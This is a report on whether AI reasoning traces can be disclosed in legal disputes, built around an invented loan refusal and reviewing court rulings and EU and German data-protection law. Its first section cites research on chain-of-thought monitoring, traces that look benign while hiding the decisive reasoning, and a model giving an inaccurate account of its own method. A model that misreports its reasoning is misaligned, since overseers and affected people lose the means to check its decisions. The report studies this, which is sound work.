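# Should AI reasoning traces be disclosable in disputes about model decisions?

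## What a reasoning trace is and who may want to see it

A reasoning trace, which researchers also call a chain of thought, is the text that a language model generates as working before its final answer. Companies and public agencies now use reasoning models, which developers train to produce long traces, when they make decisions about people. Some of those people will dispute the outcome, which raises the question of whether they, an auditor or a court should be able to obtain the trace, and on what terms. The answer depends largely on what kind of evidence the trace is, and therefore on how a model produces it.

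### From prompt to trace to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. A reasoning model generates the trace this way, then the answer. Write x for the prompt, z for a trace of T tokens and y for the answer, and the probability of the whole output is

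$P(z, y \mid x) = P(z_1 \mid x)\,P(z_2 \mid x, z_1)\cdots P(z_T \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_{T-1})\,P(y \mid x, z)$

A reasoning trace matters in a dispute mainly because the model computes its answer from the prompt and the trace together, so a different trace can lead to a different answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports experiments in which inserting a piece of reasoning into a trace reliably changed the models' answers.

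On hard problems, the model relies on the trace to hold intermediate results. Each run of the model passes information through a stack of layers in one direction, so a result from a late layer can reach an early one only through a token in the trace. Any sufficiently long series of dependent steps therefore has to go through the trace, which is why *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the model's working memory.

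A reasoning trace is still an incomplete record of the model's computation. The network does an enormous amount of arithmetic, much of it in parallel, to produce each token. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 24 ÷ 3. The trace may lay out a long division while different parts of the network simultaneously recall the result as a memorised fact, place it in the multiplication table for 8 and compute it. One line of text can follow at most one of those routes. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that later steps may also not use what the trace contains. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) cites work in which researchers could sometimes decode a model's answer from its internal activity before the reasoning had begun.

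### The loan case

The rest of this report uses one invented example. A woman applies to a lender for a loan. The lender sends her file (income, debts, employment history, address, some statistics about her neighbourhood) and its lending instructions to a reasoning model. The provider, the company that developed the model, runs it on its own servers. The model generates a trace and then a recommendation to refuse the loan. A loan officer accepts the recommendation, and the lender sends the applicant a notice citing her debt-to-income ratio as the reason. She suspects that her address served as a proxy for her race and counted against her. In AI regulation, the lender is the deployer, because it uses the model to make or support a decision, and the applicant is the affected person.

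The case is set in the United States, where the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race. LexBlog lists the other forbidden grounds: color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance, and the good-faith use of consumer credit rights. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules under the Act, issued a final rule stating that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, which is liability for a neutral-looking practice that falls harder on one group (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). Two community organisations sued on October 29 to challenge the rule, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them. While the rule stands, statistics about outcomes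 help her less under this Act, and evidence about why the lender refused *her* becomes more valuable.

A model probably doesn't need a trace to decide a file like hers. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) had four small open models approve or deny real mortgage applications without writing out any working. Each reply had a fixed format of two lines, one for the decision and one for reason codes. Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks on which a model has to think out loud from tasks on which it only tends to, and they don't consider monitoring that relies on this tendency generally robust. If her file is the second kind of task, the factor that tipped the decision may well appear in the trace, but nothing in the model's architecture forces it to.

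### Five records that are not the trace

If her lawyer writes to the lender asking for "the algorithm" or "the AI's records", the request could cover several other things.

Source code is the program that people wrote to run the model and to pass files to and from it. In an older scoring system, the code would contain the lending rule, but here it contains almost nothing about lending. If there is a rule, it is partly in the lender's instructions and partly in the weights, the billions of numbers that the provider set by training. The weights are the same for every applicant, and nobody can explain a refusal by reading them, although an expert with access to the model could rerun the applicant's file with a different address to see whether the decision changes.

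An event log records what happened and when, including the time of the request, the model version, and the officer's approval. It can show that a trace existed without including the trace's text. OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, tells customers the exact number of reasoning tokens used for each response but withholds the text.

The prompt is the text the lender sent to the model, and it is the best evidence of whether the model received the neighbourhood statistics. The trace is a separate text, but it often repeats parts of the prompt, including parts the lender would like to keep private. In *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025), researchers put a password in the prompt with an order never to reveal it. Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 almost never revealed the password in its answers to unauthorised users, but the summaries of its traces often contained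 it. Disclosing the trace can therefore reveal the lender's own instructions as well.

The last is the explanation that somebody writes after the decision. The applicant already has one, the notice. According to the CFPB's *Interp 9*, the official commentary on the notice rule, a lender must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal. The reasons must be specific, but America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a compliance note for lenders, quotes the commentary as saying that the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted. For example, the lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short.

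The lender could also ask the model afterward why it refused her. That would produce new text, which may be wrong about the original computation. Barez and colleagues cite a study of how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku model does sums like 36 + 59. Researchers who traced its internal activity found that it partly relied on something like a lookup table. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying digits, the method taught in school.

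### Who holds what

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sorts what an observer can see into four tiers: the internal computation, the raw trace as the model generated it, a processed version such as a provider's summary, and the explanation that a user gets. Each step away from the computation can lose information. A summary may drop the hedging and backtracking in the raw trace, and may read as more coherent than the original.

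The provider is most likely to have the raw trace, since the model generated it on the provider's servers, though how long it stays there depends on the provider's storage practice. The lender has whatever the provider's interface returns. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for developers building on Claude, no setting returns the raw trace. The lender can request a summary, which a different model writes. Otherwise, most recent models return an empty field. Either way, the response includes an encrypted copy of the full trace, which the lender can send back for the provider's server to decrypt when the conversation continues. OpenAI similarly offers an optional summary but no raw text, and provides an encrypted copy when it doesn't store the response itself. The applicant has only the notice.

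If she demands the trace from the lender, the lender could hand over everything it has and still give her only ciphertext that the provider alone can decrypt. If the lender instead ran an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download, on its own machines, it would have the raw trace, provided somebody had saved it. Companies that host models from several developers may also keep copies. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) recovered reasoning text for 117 of 122 sets of test runs from one such company's archive, although for some models the text was only a paraphrase of a hidden trace.

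### What the applicant, an auditor and a court each need

The applicant needs grounds to contest the refusal. A misread income figure or a remark about her neighbourhood would be enough, because she could raise either with the lender and ask for a fresh decision. The trace doesn't have to be complete for this, and a decent summary might do.

An auditor, who examines a system on behalf of a regulator or the lender itself, needs to find patterns across many cases. In their mortgage study, Agarwal and colleagues took 8,373 real applications from neighbourhoods with large minority populations and presented each one to language models twice, once as recorded and once with the figures of a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area, leaving the applicant's finances unchanged. Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the New York applications from majority-Hispanic neighbourhoods and 34.0% of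 the same applications after the swap. Mistral-7B showed almost no gap in decisions, but when it denied both versions, it usually gave more reasons for denying the minority-neighbourhood one. No single file would have revealed either pattern. The researchers found both without any reasoning traces, by controlling the inputs and comparing decisions and stated reasons. The study therefore supports giving auditors access to the model more than it supports giving them traces, though traces might still help to explain a gap once an auditor has found it.

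Existing rules on access mostly concern this kind of system-level material. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) compares what laws and rulings let auditors, regulators, courts and affected people obtain, on a scale that includes documentation, black-box testing, the model or its formula, and the model with its training data. The reasoning trace for a single refusal has no obvious place on that scale.

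A court needs proof of one fact, here whether race counted against this applicant. Its main tool is discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant material. Discovery is broader in the United States than elsewhere. In *Cahoo*, a suit over Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud, the plaintiffs used discovery to seek the system's decision trees and the reasons for each change to them. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) recounts how the private contractors resisted, arguing that this material was a trade secret. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable precautions to protect. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that nobody can tell whether source code meets this definition without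 someone examining it first.

Courts can have a reasoning trace examined without making it public. During in camera review, the judge inspects the material privately and does not release it to the other side or the public. A protective order lets the other side see the material but limits who can see it and how they can use it, for instance by allowing access only to lawyers and hired experts. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) also describes phased disclosure, in which a party hands over a little at first and must disclose more only if the early material suggests a problem.

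### How much a trace can prove

A trace's value as proof depends on its faithfulness, the extent to which it states the factors that actually produced the answer. Barez and colleagues say a faithful trace must identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they led to the decision, though it need not list every computation. One of their tests is to replace a step with its opposite. If the trace contains "her debts are too high" and the model still refuses her after a tester changes this to "her debts are low", the step did not affect the decision.

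Monitorability, a looser property, is how well a reader of the trace can detect or predict what the model does, even if the trace is incomplete. It depends on the reader as well as the text. Li and colleagues had a jury of three language models grade security analyses using the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer. The jury graded one model's analyses correctly 42% of the time, while giving every analysis the most common grade would have been correct 53% of the time.

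*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) shows how researchers measure faithfulness and monitorability, and both methods apply easily to the loan. For faithfulness, a predictor reads the trace and the decision on her file, then guesses the decision on a slightly altered file, such as one with another address. The score is how much better it guesses with the trace than without. For monitorability, the researchers change something in the input that alters the decision, and a monitor that sees only the trace has to detect the influence. The score depends on how well the monitor catches real influences and avoids false alarms.

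The court mostly needs a faithful trace, since it has to decide what produced this refusal. An auditor can get by with monitorability, because traces that mention the address only some of the time may still reveal, over thousands of files, that the model uses it. Even one mention of her neighbourhood gives the applicant some evidence, but a trace that never mentions it does little to clear the lender, because, as Korbak and colleagues warn, a trace can look benign while the reasoning that matters happens in the model's internal activity.

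There are two main objections to giving any of these people the trace. The first is that traces may contain trade secrets, and competitors could use them for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. OpenAI already has safeguards against distillation. The second is that disclosure could make traces less faithful. Korbak and colleagues fear that visible traces would bring training pressure, meaning rewards or selection in training that change what a model writes in its traces. They fear this pressure would make traces "look safe" for legal and reputational reasons but reveal less.

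## Court rulings on secret decision algorithms

The applicant's lawyer would probably look for precedents in disputes over older software, such as risk scores, programs that interpret DNA, and formulas that set disability benefits. In each dispute below, someone wanted to check a decision and learned that the method was secret. The judges rarely doubted that the secret was genuine, but they disagreed about what the person had to show before seeing it and whether something less than the full method would be enough.

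### A prison sentence and a secret risk score

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors also believed he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending by comparing a person with a group with similar histories. It rated Loomis high-risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

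Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, considers it a trade secret and does not disclose how it weighs the factors or calculates the scores. Loomis argued that relying on such a score violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, which entitles a defendant to be sentenced on accurate information. He cited *Gardner v. Florida*, a 1977 case in which a judge had sentenced a man to death based partly on a report that the man's lawyers never saw in full. A plurality of the US Supreme Court found that this denied him due process.

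In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin didn't think due process required that Loomis be able to check whether the COMPAS program turned correct answers about him into a sensible risk score. Loomis and the judge had the same copy of the COMPAS report, which included the scores and a list of 21 questions with their answers, such as the number of his previous arrests, given as 12. He could correct a wrong answer and use other evidence to argue that a score was too high.

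Loomis also objected that COMPAS took his sex into account, and he thought it treated being male as a risk factor. The State replied that the program assessed men and women identically and then compared each person with others of the same sex. Because the method was secret, neither the parties nor the court could establish which account was right. The court still approved the use of sex, reasoning that it made the scores more accurate.

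The court ordered warnings instead of disclosure. Any presentence report with COMPAS scores must now include a written notice that the developer has invoked secrecy to withhold the method, that nobody has yet validated the scores on a Wisconsin population, and that some studies raise the question of whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

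I think lenders and providers could overstate how much this ruling helps them. Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, so the court did not have to decide whether his expert could examine the program under a protective order. The scores also seem to have made little difference. The trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without them, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged that sentence if it had not mentioned COMPAS.

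### One DNA program, two outcomes

TrueAllele is a program for interpreting DNA samples that contain very little material or a mixture from several people. It reports a likelihood ratio:

$\text{LR} = \dfrac{P(\text{DNA data} \mid \text{the suspect contributed})}{P(\text{DNA data} \mid \text{an unrelated person contributed})}$

The higher the ratio, the stronger the evidence against the suspect. The software's developer, Cybergenetics, publishes the mathematical method but keeps the source code, about 170,000 lines, secret. Defendants in California and New Jersey both asked for the code, but only the New Jersey defendant got it.

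The California defendant, Martell Chubbs, was charged with murder for the 1977 killing of a 17-year-old in Long Beach. One laboratory found that his DNA matched a sample from the victim, and that about one in 10,000 African Americans would also match. TrueAllele calculated that the match was 1.62 quintillion times more probable than a coincidence. Chubbs's lawyer pointed to the gap between these figures and asked for the program's code. The trial judge ordered Mark Perlin, who co-founded Cybergenetics and created TrueAllele, to produce it, reasoning that Chubbs could not otherwise cross-examine him properly. A protective order would keep the code secret. The prosecution still refused to provide it, so the judge excluded the TrueAllele results.

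In *The People v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015), the California Court of Appeal overturned the disclosure order. It applied a three-step test from civil cases. First, the owner must prove that the information is a trade secret. The person seeking it must then show, with specifics, that it is relevant and necessary to the case. If they do, the owner must explain why a protective order would not protect it adequately.

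Chubbs failed to show that he needed the code. His DNA expert had called access to it the only satisfactory way to check the analysis, but had not explained how he would use it or what it might reveal. Chubbs later offered a declaration from another expert, but the appeal court refused to consider it because the trial judge had never seen it. He already had the manuals, the patent documents and many articles about the method, and Cybergenetics had offered to run further tests on data from the defence. The court also held that the constitutional right to confront witnesses did not entitle him to privileged material before trial.

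Another California defendant lost a similar request in 2018. Justia's summary of the ruling, *California v. Superior Court (Dominguez)* (2018), reports that an appeal court told the trial court to deny him the software and source code of STRmix, a rival program, and the developer's internal validation studies.

The New Jersey defendant, Corey Pickett, was a suspect in a 2017 shooting in Jersey City that killed one person and wounded a ten-year-old girl. TrueAllele identified him as a source of DNA on a revolver and a ski mask. No New Jersey court had yet accepted the program, so prosecutors asked for a Frye hearing, at which a judge decides whether experts in the relevant fields generally accept a new scientific method. Perlin testified for two days, and the defence asked for the program's code before cross-examining him.

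In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, ordered disclosure under a protective order. Like the California judges, it required the defendant to show a particular need for the material. It said trial judges should consider whether the request has a rational basis, including expert support; how specific it is; how the court could protect the company's secret; and anything else unusual about the case. Pickett had much better expert support than Chubbs. Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer who had reviewed the code of two other DNA programs, submitted 24 pages on how errors get into such software, which materials he needed and how he would examine them.

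He also cited two cases. New York City had used a program called FST in thousands of prosecutions before a federal judge made its code available. Reviewers found that it silently dropped some of the DNA data from the calculation, which led it to overstate the likelihood of guilt. In New Jersey, reviewers had found errors in a breathalyser's code after the state's highest court ordered its disclosure.

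The court did not find the 36 validation studies of TrueAllele that Cybergenetics could cite independent enough. Only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin was an author of six. None established that the code correctly carried out the published method. DNA software is also harder to test from the outside than a breathalyser. A blood test can show whether a breathalyser's reading is close to the true value, but there is no true value to compare the software's likelihood ratio with.

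Eighteen courts had already refused to let defendants examine TrueAllele's code. The New Jersey judges called these rulings a "house of cards" because later courts had repeated an early Pennsylvania ruling without looking closely at the evidence behind it. That evidence included Perlin's own studies. The California court had cited the Pennsylvania ruling when it decided against Chubbs.

Reading the code isn't necessarily the best way to find an error. The New Jersey court cited mistakes in STRmix as a reason for disclosure, but acknowledged that testing had revealed them before anyone found them by reading the code. Thirteen days after the ruling, STRmix (2021) objected that outside groups had given the court some incorrect information about its software.

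Slides by Cybergenetics (2022) suggest another way to examine a result. They compare the ratios that different programs and methods calculate from the Chubbs data, which range from ten thousand to TrueAllele's 1.62 quintillion. Two versions of the program LikeLTD differ by a factor of more than a thousand. The comparison doesn't require TrueAllele's source code, and it shows how much the result depends on the choice of program, although it can't establish which program is right.

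The two sides in New Jersey agreed in principle on a protective order but not on its terms. Under Cybergenetics' first offer, an expert would read the code on the company's computer while supervised and filmed, and could take only handwritten notes. Any breach would bring an automatic fine of a million dollars. Perlin estimated that reading all of the code would take about eight and a half years. The appeal court left the details to the trial judge but criticised these terms. It noted that the model order of a federal court in California, which hears some of the country's most valuable patent disputes, has no automatic fine and lets experts print parts of the code. If the applicant won access to her trace, she could face similar terms, and permission to read it only on a screen in the provider's office might be of little use to her expert.

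### Idaho's disability budgets

The loan case is closer to *K.W. v. Armstrong* than to any of the criminal cases, because the plaintiffs in *K.W.* wanted to see how the state had assessed each of them. They were adults with developmental disabilities who received care at home through Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. To set each person's annual budget, Idaho had an assessor interview the person, usually with a relative or guardian, and enter the findings in a form. Software then calculated the budget from the form. For one plaintiff, it started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 because of her living situation, and made further adjustments.

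Some people lost as much as 40% of their benefits, according to the Associated Press (2016). When the group asked how the state had calculated the new budgets, officials replied that the formula was a trade secret and exempt from Idaho's public records law, but they later dropped that claim.

The records let the plaintiffs show that the formula was poor. Idaho started with data on 3,512 participants, but so much of it was wrong or missing that the software could use only 733 records to build the formula. The state itself estimated that up to 15% of participants would get an inadequate budget. Before Idaho abolished human reconsideration, officials raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered. In its *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho held that the formula violated due process because it was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people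 of their benefits.

Participants still could not use the assessment booklet at an appeal hearing. Assessors rated each person in this booklet of about 20 pages, published by Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, with prompts such as "copies a circle from an example". They added up the points on each page and copied the totals by hand onto worksheets. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at particular questions and answers but could not copy them. The publisher claimed that copying would cause it substantial losses, and that confidentiality stopped people from preparing for the test.

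The judge weighed this harm against the participants' need under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case. To decide how much process the government owes someone, a court considers what that person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to go wrong, how much another safeguard would help, and what it would cost the government. He concluded that the risk of a mistaken cut outweighed the publisher's possible losses. Participants couldn't prove a mistake in the booklet at a hearing where they couldn't use it. He suggested a protective order and access to only the necessary parts, typically the scoring pages and worksheets. Idaho had to draft a plan to let participants see those parts and present them on appeal.

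Three months later, after a partial settlement, the *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho greatly widened access to the general method. It allows anyone, not just participants, to inspect and copy the budget formulas, the software, the data behind them and the assessors' training manuals, but does not extend this access to the booklet.

The plaintiffs filed the case in January 2012, and in March 2016 the court awarded them $400,234.26 in legal fees. One of their lawyers told a Senate committee that the families had gained access to the algorithms only through litigation (*Testimony of Ritchie Eppink*, 2023). The secrecy dispute then resumed with another assessment tool, the Supports Intensity Scale. The ACLU of Idaho (2023), which represents the plaintiffs, announced that the judge had refused to let the state keep its decision-making procedures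 secret. The plaintiffs argued that, to appeal, people needed both the assessment tools and an account of how the state reached its decisions (Idaho Business Review, *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit*, 2023).

Even so, they have waited a long time for a fair system. Idaho agreed to finish a new one by 2020 and then missed a final deadline of 2022, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool*. In 2024 the court appointed a special master to help the parties carry out the settlement, according to the ACLU of Idaho's case page, *K.W. v. Armstrong*.

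### What separated the wins from the losses

The stakes don't explain these outcomes. Loomis and Chubbs faced prison and lost, while the Idaho plaintiffs won in a dispute over benefits. The New Jersey judges stressed that Pickett's liberty was at stake, but the California court treated a murder defendant much as it would have treated a company in a contract dispute.

Whether a party showed a specific need for disclosure explains the rulings better. This is the clearest difference between Chubbs and Pickett, who wanted the same code from the same company. The Idaho judge could also describe exactly how an assessor might add up the wrong numbers and how much money the mistake could cost. Loomis's expert raised serious doubts about COMPAS, including whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, but the trial judge insisted that the score had changed nothing, which made it hard to show that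 those doubts mattered.

This requirement is somewhat circular, because a person may need to see the secret to explain what is wrong with it. Pickett avoided the problem by pointing to errors in similar programs. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* proposes a more general way to avoid it, for both generative AI and older scoring systems. Decision-makers can usually disclose error rates and outcomes for different groups without revealing their methods. If those figures look bad, the decision-maker should have to justify them or disclose more. Idaho's 62% would have been a good trigger, because anyone could recognize it as evidence of trouble without seeing the formula.

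The burden of proving that the method worked also mattered. New Jersey's prosecutors needed a judge to accept TrueAllele before they could use it, so gaps in their evidence counted against them. Loomis had no such advantage, because the ordinary rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing in Wisconsin. The loan applicant's position would fall between these two, depending on the lender's defense. If the lender relied on the model's reasoning, she could ask the court to make the lender substantiate it. If the lender relied only on her debts and income, she would have to explain why the trace was relevant.

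The option of a protective order helped Pickett and the Idaho plaintiffs, but only because the judges had already found that they needed the material. The trial judge offered one in Chubbs's case too, but it made no difference on appeal because the court saw no need that would justify disclosure on any terms.

A government made the decision in all of these cases, even when a private company owned the software, so the Constitution applied, and the Idaho plaintiffs won on constitutional grounds. A private lender doesn't owe an applicant constitutional due process. To get the trace, she would need a statute or a lawsuit in which it was relevant evidence. The criminal rulings help her somewhat. The test California applied to Chubbs came from civil litigation, and New Jersey's Appellate Division observed that judges across the country often order disclosure of source code in civil cases, under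 protective orders, when a party makes an adequate showing.

I would not estimate odds of success from these cases, because many disputes end in a deal or a plea and the published rulings cover only some of them. According to Cybergenetics' slides, Chubbs pleaded no contest in 2016, so no trial tested the TrueAllele evidence against him. The broadest access in Idaho came through a settlement. Chubbs's prosecutors were willing to lose the DNA results rather than hand over the code, and if they had not appealed, the case would have left no appellate ruling. The ruling they won is an unpublished opinion, which California's rules generally bar parties and courts from citing.

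### From source code to a reasoning trace

The same source code handles every case until someone changes it, so a review for one defendant can help thousands of others, as it did with FST. A reasoning trace covers only one case, so someone who read the applicant's trace would learn little about how the model treats anyone else.

The reason for disclosing source code also applies poorly to traces. Pickett's expert wanted to know whether TrueAllele did what its developer claimed, and the code contains the instructions the computer follows. A trace contains no such instructions and is an incomplete record of what the model computed. A lender could therefore cite the rule from Chubbs's case to oppose the applicant's request. The California Court of Appeal, quoting an earlier California decision, said "it is not enough that a trade secret might be useful". The lender would argue that rerunning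 her file with a different address is a better test of discrimination and doesn't require the trace.

I find that argument fairly strong on whether her address can affect the model's decisions, but weaker on what happened in her case. A rerun may produce a different trace and even a different decision, so it can't replace the original record. Older software isn't always repeatable either. Pickett's lawyers argued that TrueAllele was likely to return very different ratios for the same sample in successive tests. But the source code usually still exists when the dispute begins, whereas a trace is gone if nobody saved it.

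The Idaho booklet is a closer precedent. Like a trace, it showed how one person's assessment was worked out, and the judge wanted that person to be able to find mistakes in it. His solution would suit a trace well. The court could order disclosure of the relevant passages, restrict who may read them and keep the rest of the system secret. The material for a single loan decision might run to a few pages, so the applicant's expert would need far less than eight and a half years to review it.

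But an error in the booklet directly affected the budget, because the state's rules required it to use those scores and the software converted them into a dollar amount. An error in a trace may have had no effect on the answer. Suppose the model writes that the applicant earns $30,000 when she earns $50,000. The trace would give her expert a specific error to test, but it would not prove that the error caused the refusal. Someone would still have to correct the figure and rerun the model, preferably several times, to see whether the decision changes.

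Both sides could cite Loomis's case. The lender would point out that the Supreme Court of Wisconsin was satisfied with access to the inputs and the result, without the calculation. The applicant could reply that Loomis at least saw the answers the program relied on, while she has only a notice about her debt-to-income ratio. On that reasoning she has a better claim to the file and prompt than to the trace, and I think her lawyer should ask for them first. If the trace is disclosed, the court could follow Wisconsin's example and attach a written warning that a trace can omit the factor that decided the outcome. Loomis's case doesn't show whether judges take such warnings seriously.

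Judges would also have to decide what sort of record a trace is. ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness* (2026), a tutorial for lawyers, argues that the logs of AI agents are designed objects, because engineers decide long before any dispute what to record, in how much detail and for how long. These choices limit what anyone can later learn from the log. The tutorial initially suggests that companies make them to defend themselves, but later drops the idea. That seems right to me, since engineers have ordinary reasons such as cost and debugging. In August 2026 its publisher was still waiting for the first court order to squarely test whether an agent's log is authentic. Even proving that the provider stored a trace unaltered would show only that the model wrote it, not that the text accounts for the decision.

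Even if the loan applicant wins against the lender, she may not get the trace, because the provider may hold the only readable copy. Chubbs's lawyer had a similar difficulty with Perlin, whose company was in Pennsylvania. She obtained a California certificate for an out-of-state subpoena, and a Pennsylvania judge then ordered Perlin to comply, leaving the trade-secret question to the California court. The loan applicant could try the same route against the provider, but she would have to show why she needed the trace, and the provider would have to have kept it.

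## Statutory rights to reasons and to records

Unless the loan applicant sues, her claim to the trace must rest on a statute. None of the laws most likely to help her mentions reasoning traces. Most of them entitle her to an explanation, and some make companies keep logs that she has no right to see. She can get the trace only indirectly, by arguing that it contains her personal data or that it is evidence in a lawsuit. European law offers her the most help, so we will assume for now that she lives in Vienna and applied to a lender there.

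### The refused phone contract

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people see the data that companies hold about them. For automated decisions, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, explained that phrase in a case about a ten-euro-a-month phone contract.

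The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a customer, CK, who was refused a mobile phone contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from telling her more, and lost in 2019. It still told her nothing more, and the city of Vienna, responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that she had already received enough information.

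The information she had received was probably wrong. Dun & Bradstreet had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her indicated very good credit, but the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay ten euros a month.

CK went to another court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to determine what information the company had to give her. This included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that she could check this information, the expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to provide a list of scores calculated with the same rule over the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

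The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to let her understand which of her data the company had used, and the company could not refuse to give one because the system was complex. The judges read "logic" in the English text broadly, partly because the Czech version has a word for "procedure" and the Polish one a word for "principles". They also reasoned that people must understand the reasons for an automated decision to properly use their Article 22 rights to give their view of it and contest it.

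Sending CK the formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. As for the two conflicting assessments, CK could use her ordinary right of access to obtain the one made for the phone company, and Dun & Bradstreet had to explain why it differed from the one she had seen.

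If the company believed that the explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it had to give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which would weigh the interests and decide how much CK could see. Austrian law generally ruled out access when it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR precludes such a rule, because EU law requires the interests to be balanced case by case and a national legislature can't fix the result in advance.

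This is more generous than the test California applied to Martell Chubbs, because CK did not have to prove she needed the secret material before a judge or regulator could see it.

### When the right begins

The right in Article 15(1)(h) depends on an automated decision, and the lender would argue that a person made this one because a loan officer approved the refusal of the applicant's loan. But in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score relies heavily on it. If the loan officer accepts nearly every recommendation, the applicant can argue that the model's recommendation was the decision. One difference from her case is that SCHUFA and the companies that used its scores were separate businesses.

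She would also have to point to an actual decision. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), set aside an order against a credit bureau on 11 June because the lower court had established only that harm was possible. A mail-order company had looked up a customer's score in April 2019. The lower court found that a poor score could lead to customers automatically being refused payment by invoice or in instalments, but it did not establish whether anyone had refused this customer anything.

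Until the autumn, German courts disagreed about how much credit bureaus must disclose about their scores. An appeal court in Dresden had ordered the credit bureau SCHUFA to reveal more about its methods. An appeal court in Stuttgart held that a bureau did not have to disclose how it weighted its criteria, because it only produces a profile and the company using the profile makes the decision. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the Stuttgart judges cited *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in support. That ruling could support either court's position, since the CJEU had granted a right to an explanation but had not required disclosure of the formula.

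On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided four of the Dresden cases, and *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) describes the written reasons. In 2023, SCHUFA had sent the claimants letters listing their scores and a risk rating for each type of data, such as past defaults or length of credit history. The judges sent the cases back to Dresden, which must check whether each score determined how a bank or shop treated the claimant. Where it did, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against one another. It can't refuse merely by calling the method a business secret, although German case law had treated the weighting as one since 2014.

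The court made it fairly easy for claimants to prove that a score was decisive, even though they can't see how a bank made its decision. Nicolas (2026) explains in *SCHUFA-Urteil* that a claimant only has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company turned her down soon afterward. The court then presumes that the score was the reason. According to Rijo, six other appeal courts had demanded too much of consumers on this point.

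Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes the presumption, likening it to lightning followed by thunder, but criticises the court for granting a full explanation only after someone has suffered a disadvantage. On this view, the ruling turns a right to question powerful systems into a way to limit damage afterward. The loss is serious for anyone who wants to check a system before it harms them, but very small for the loan applicant, who has already been refused.

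The judges left it to Dresden to decide how detailed the explanation must be, but Germany has since legislated on that point in section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, which took effect on 20 November 2026. Under the version a parliamentary committee recommended in April (Bundestag, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz*, 2026), a company that produces a score must disclose on request which data and criteria it used, the relative weight of the most influential ones, and how meaningful the score is. It must keep the necessary information for a year. The section also forbids using address data, age or sex to produce a score. If the applicant lived in Germany and the trace showed the model using her address to produce a score, she would have evidence of a breach without having to prove anything about race.

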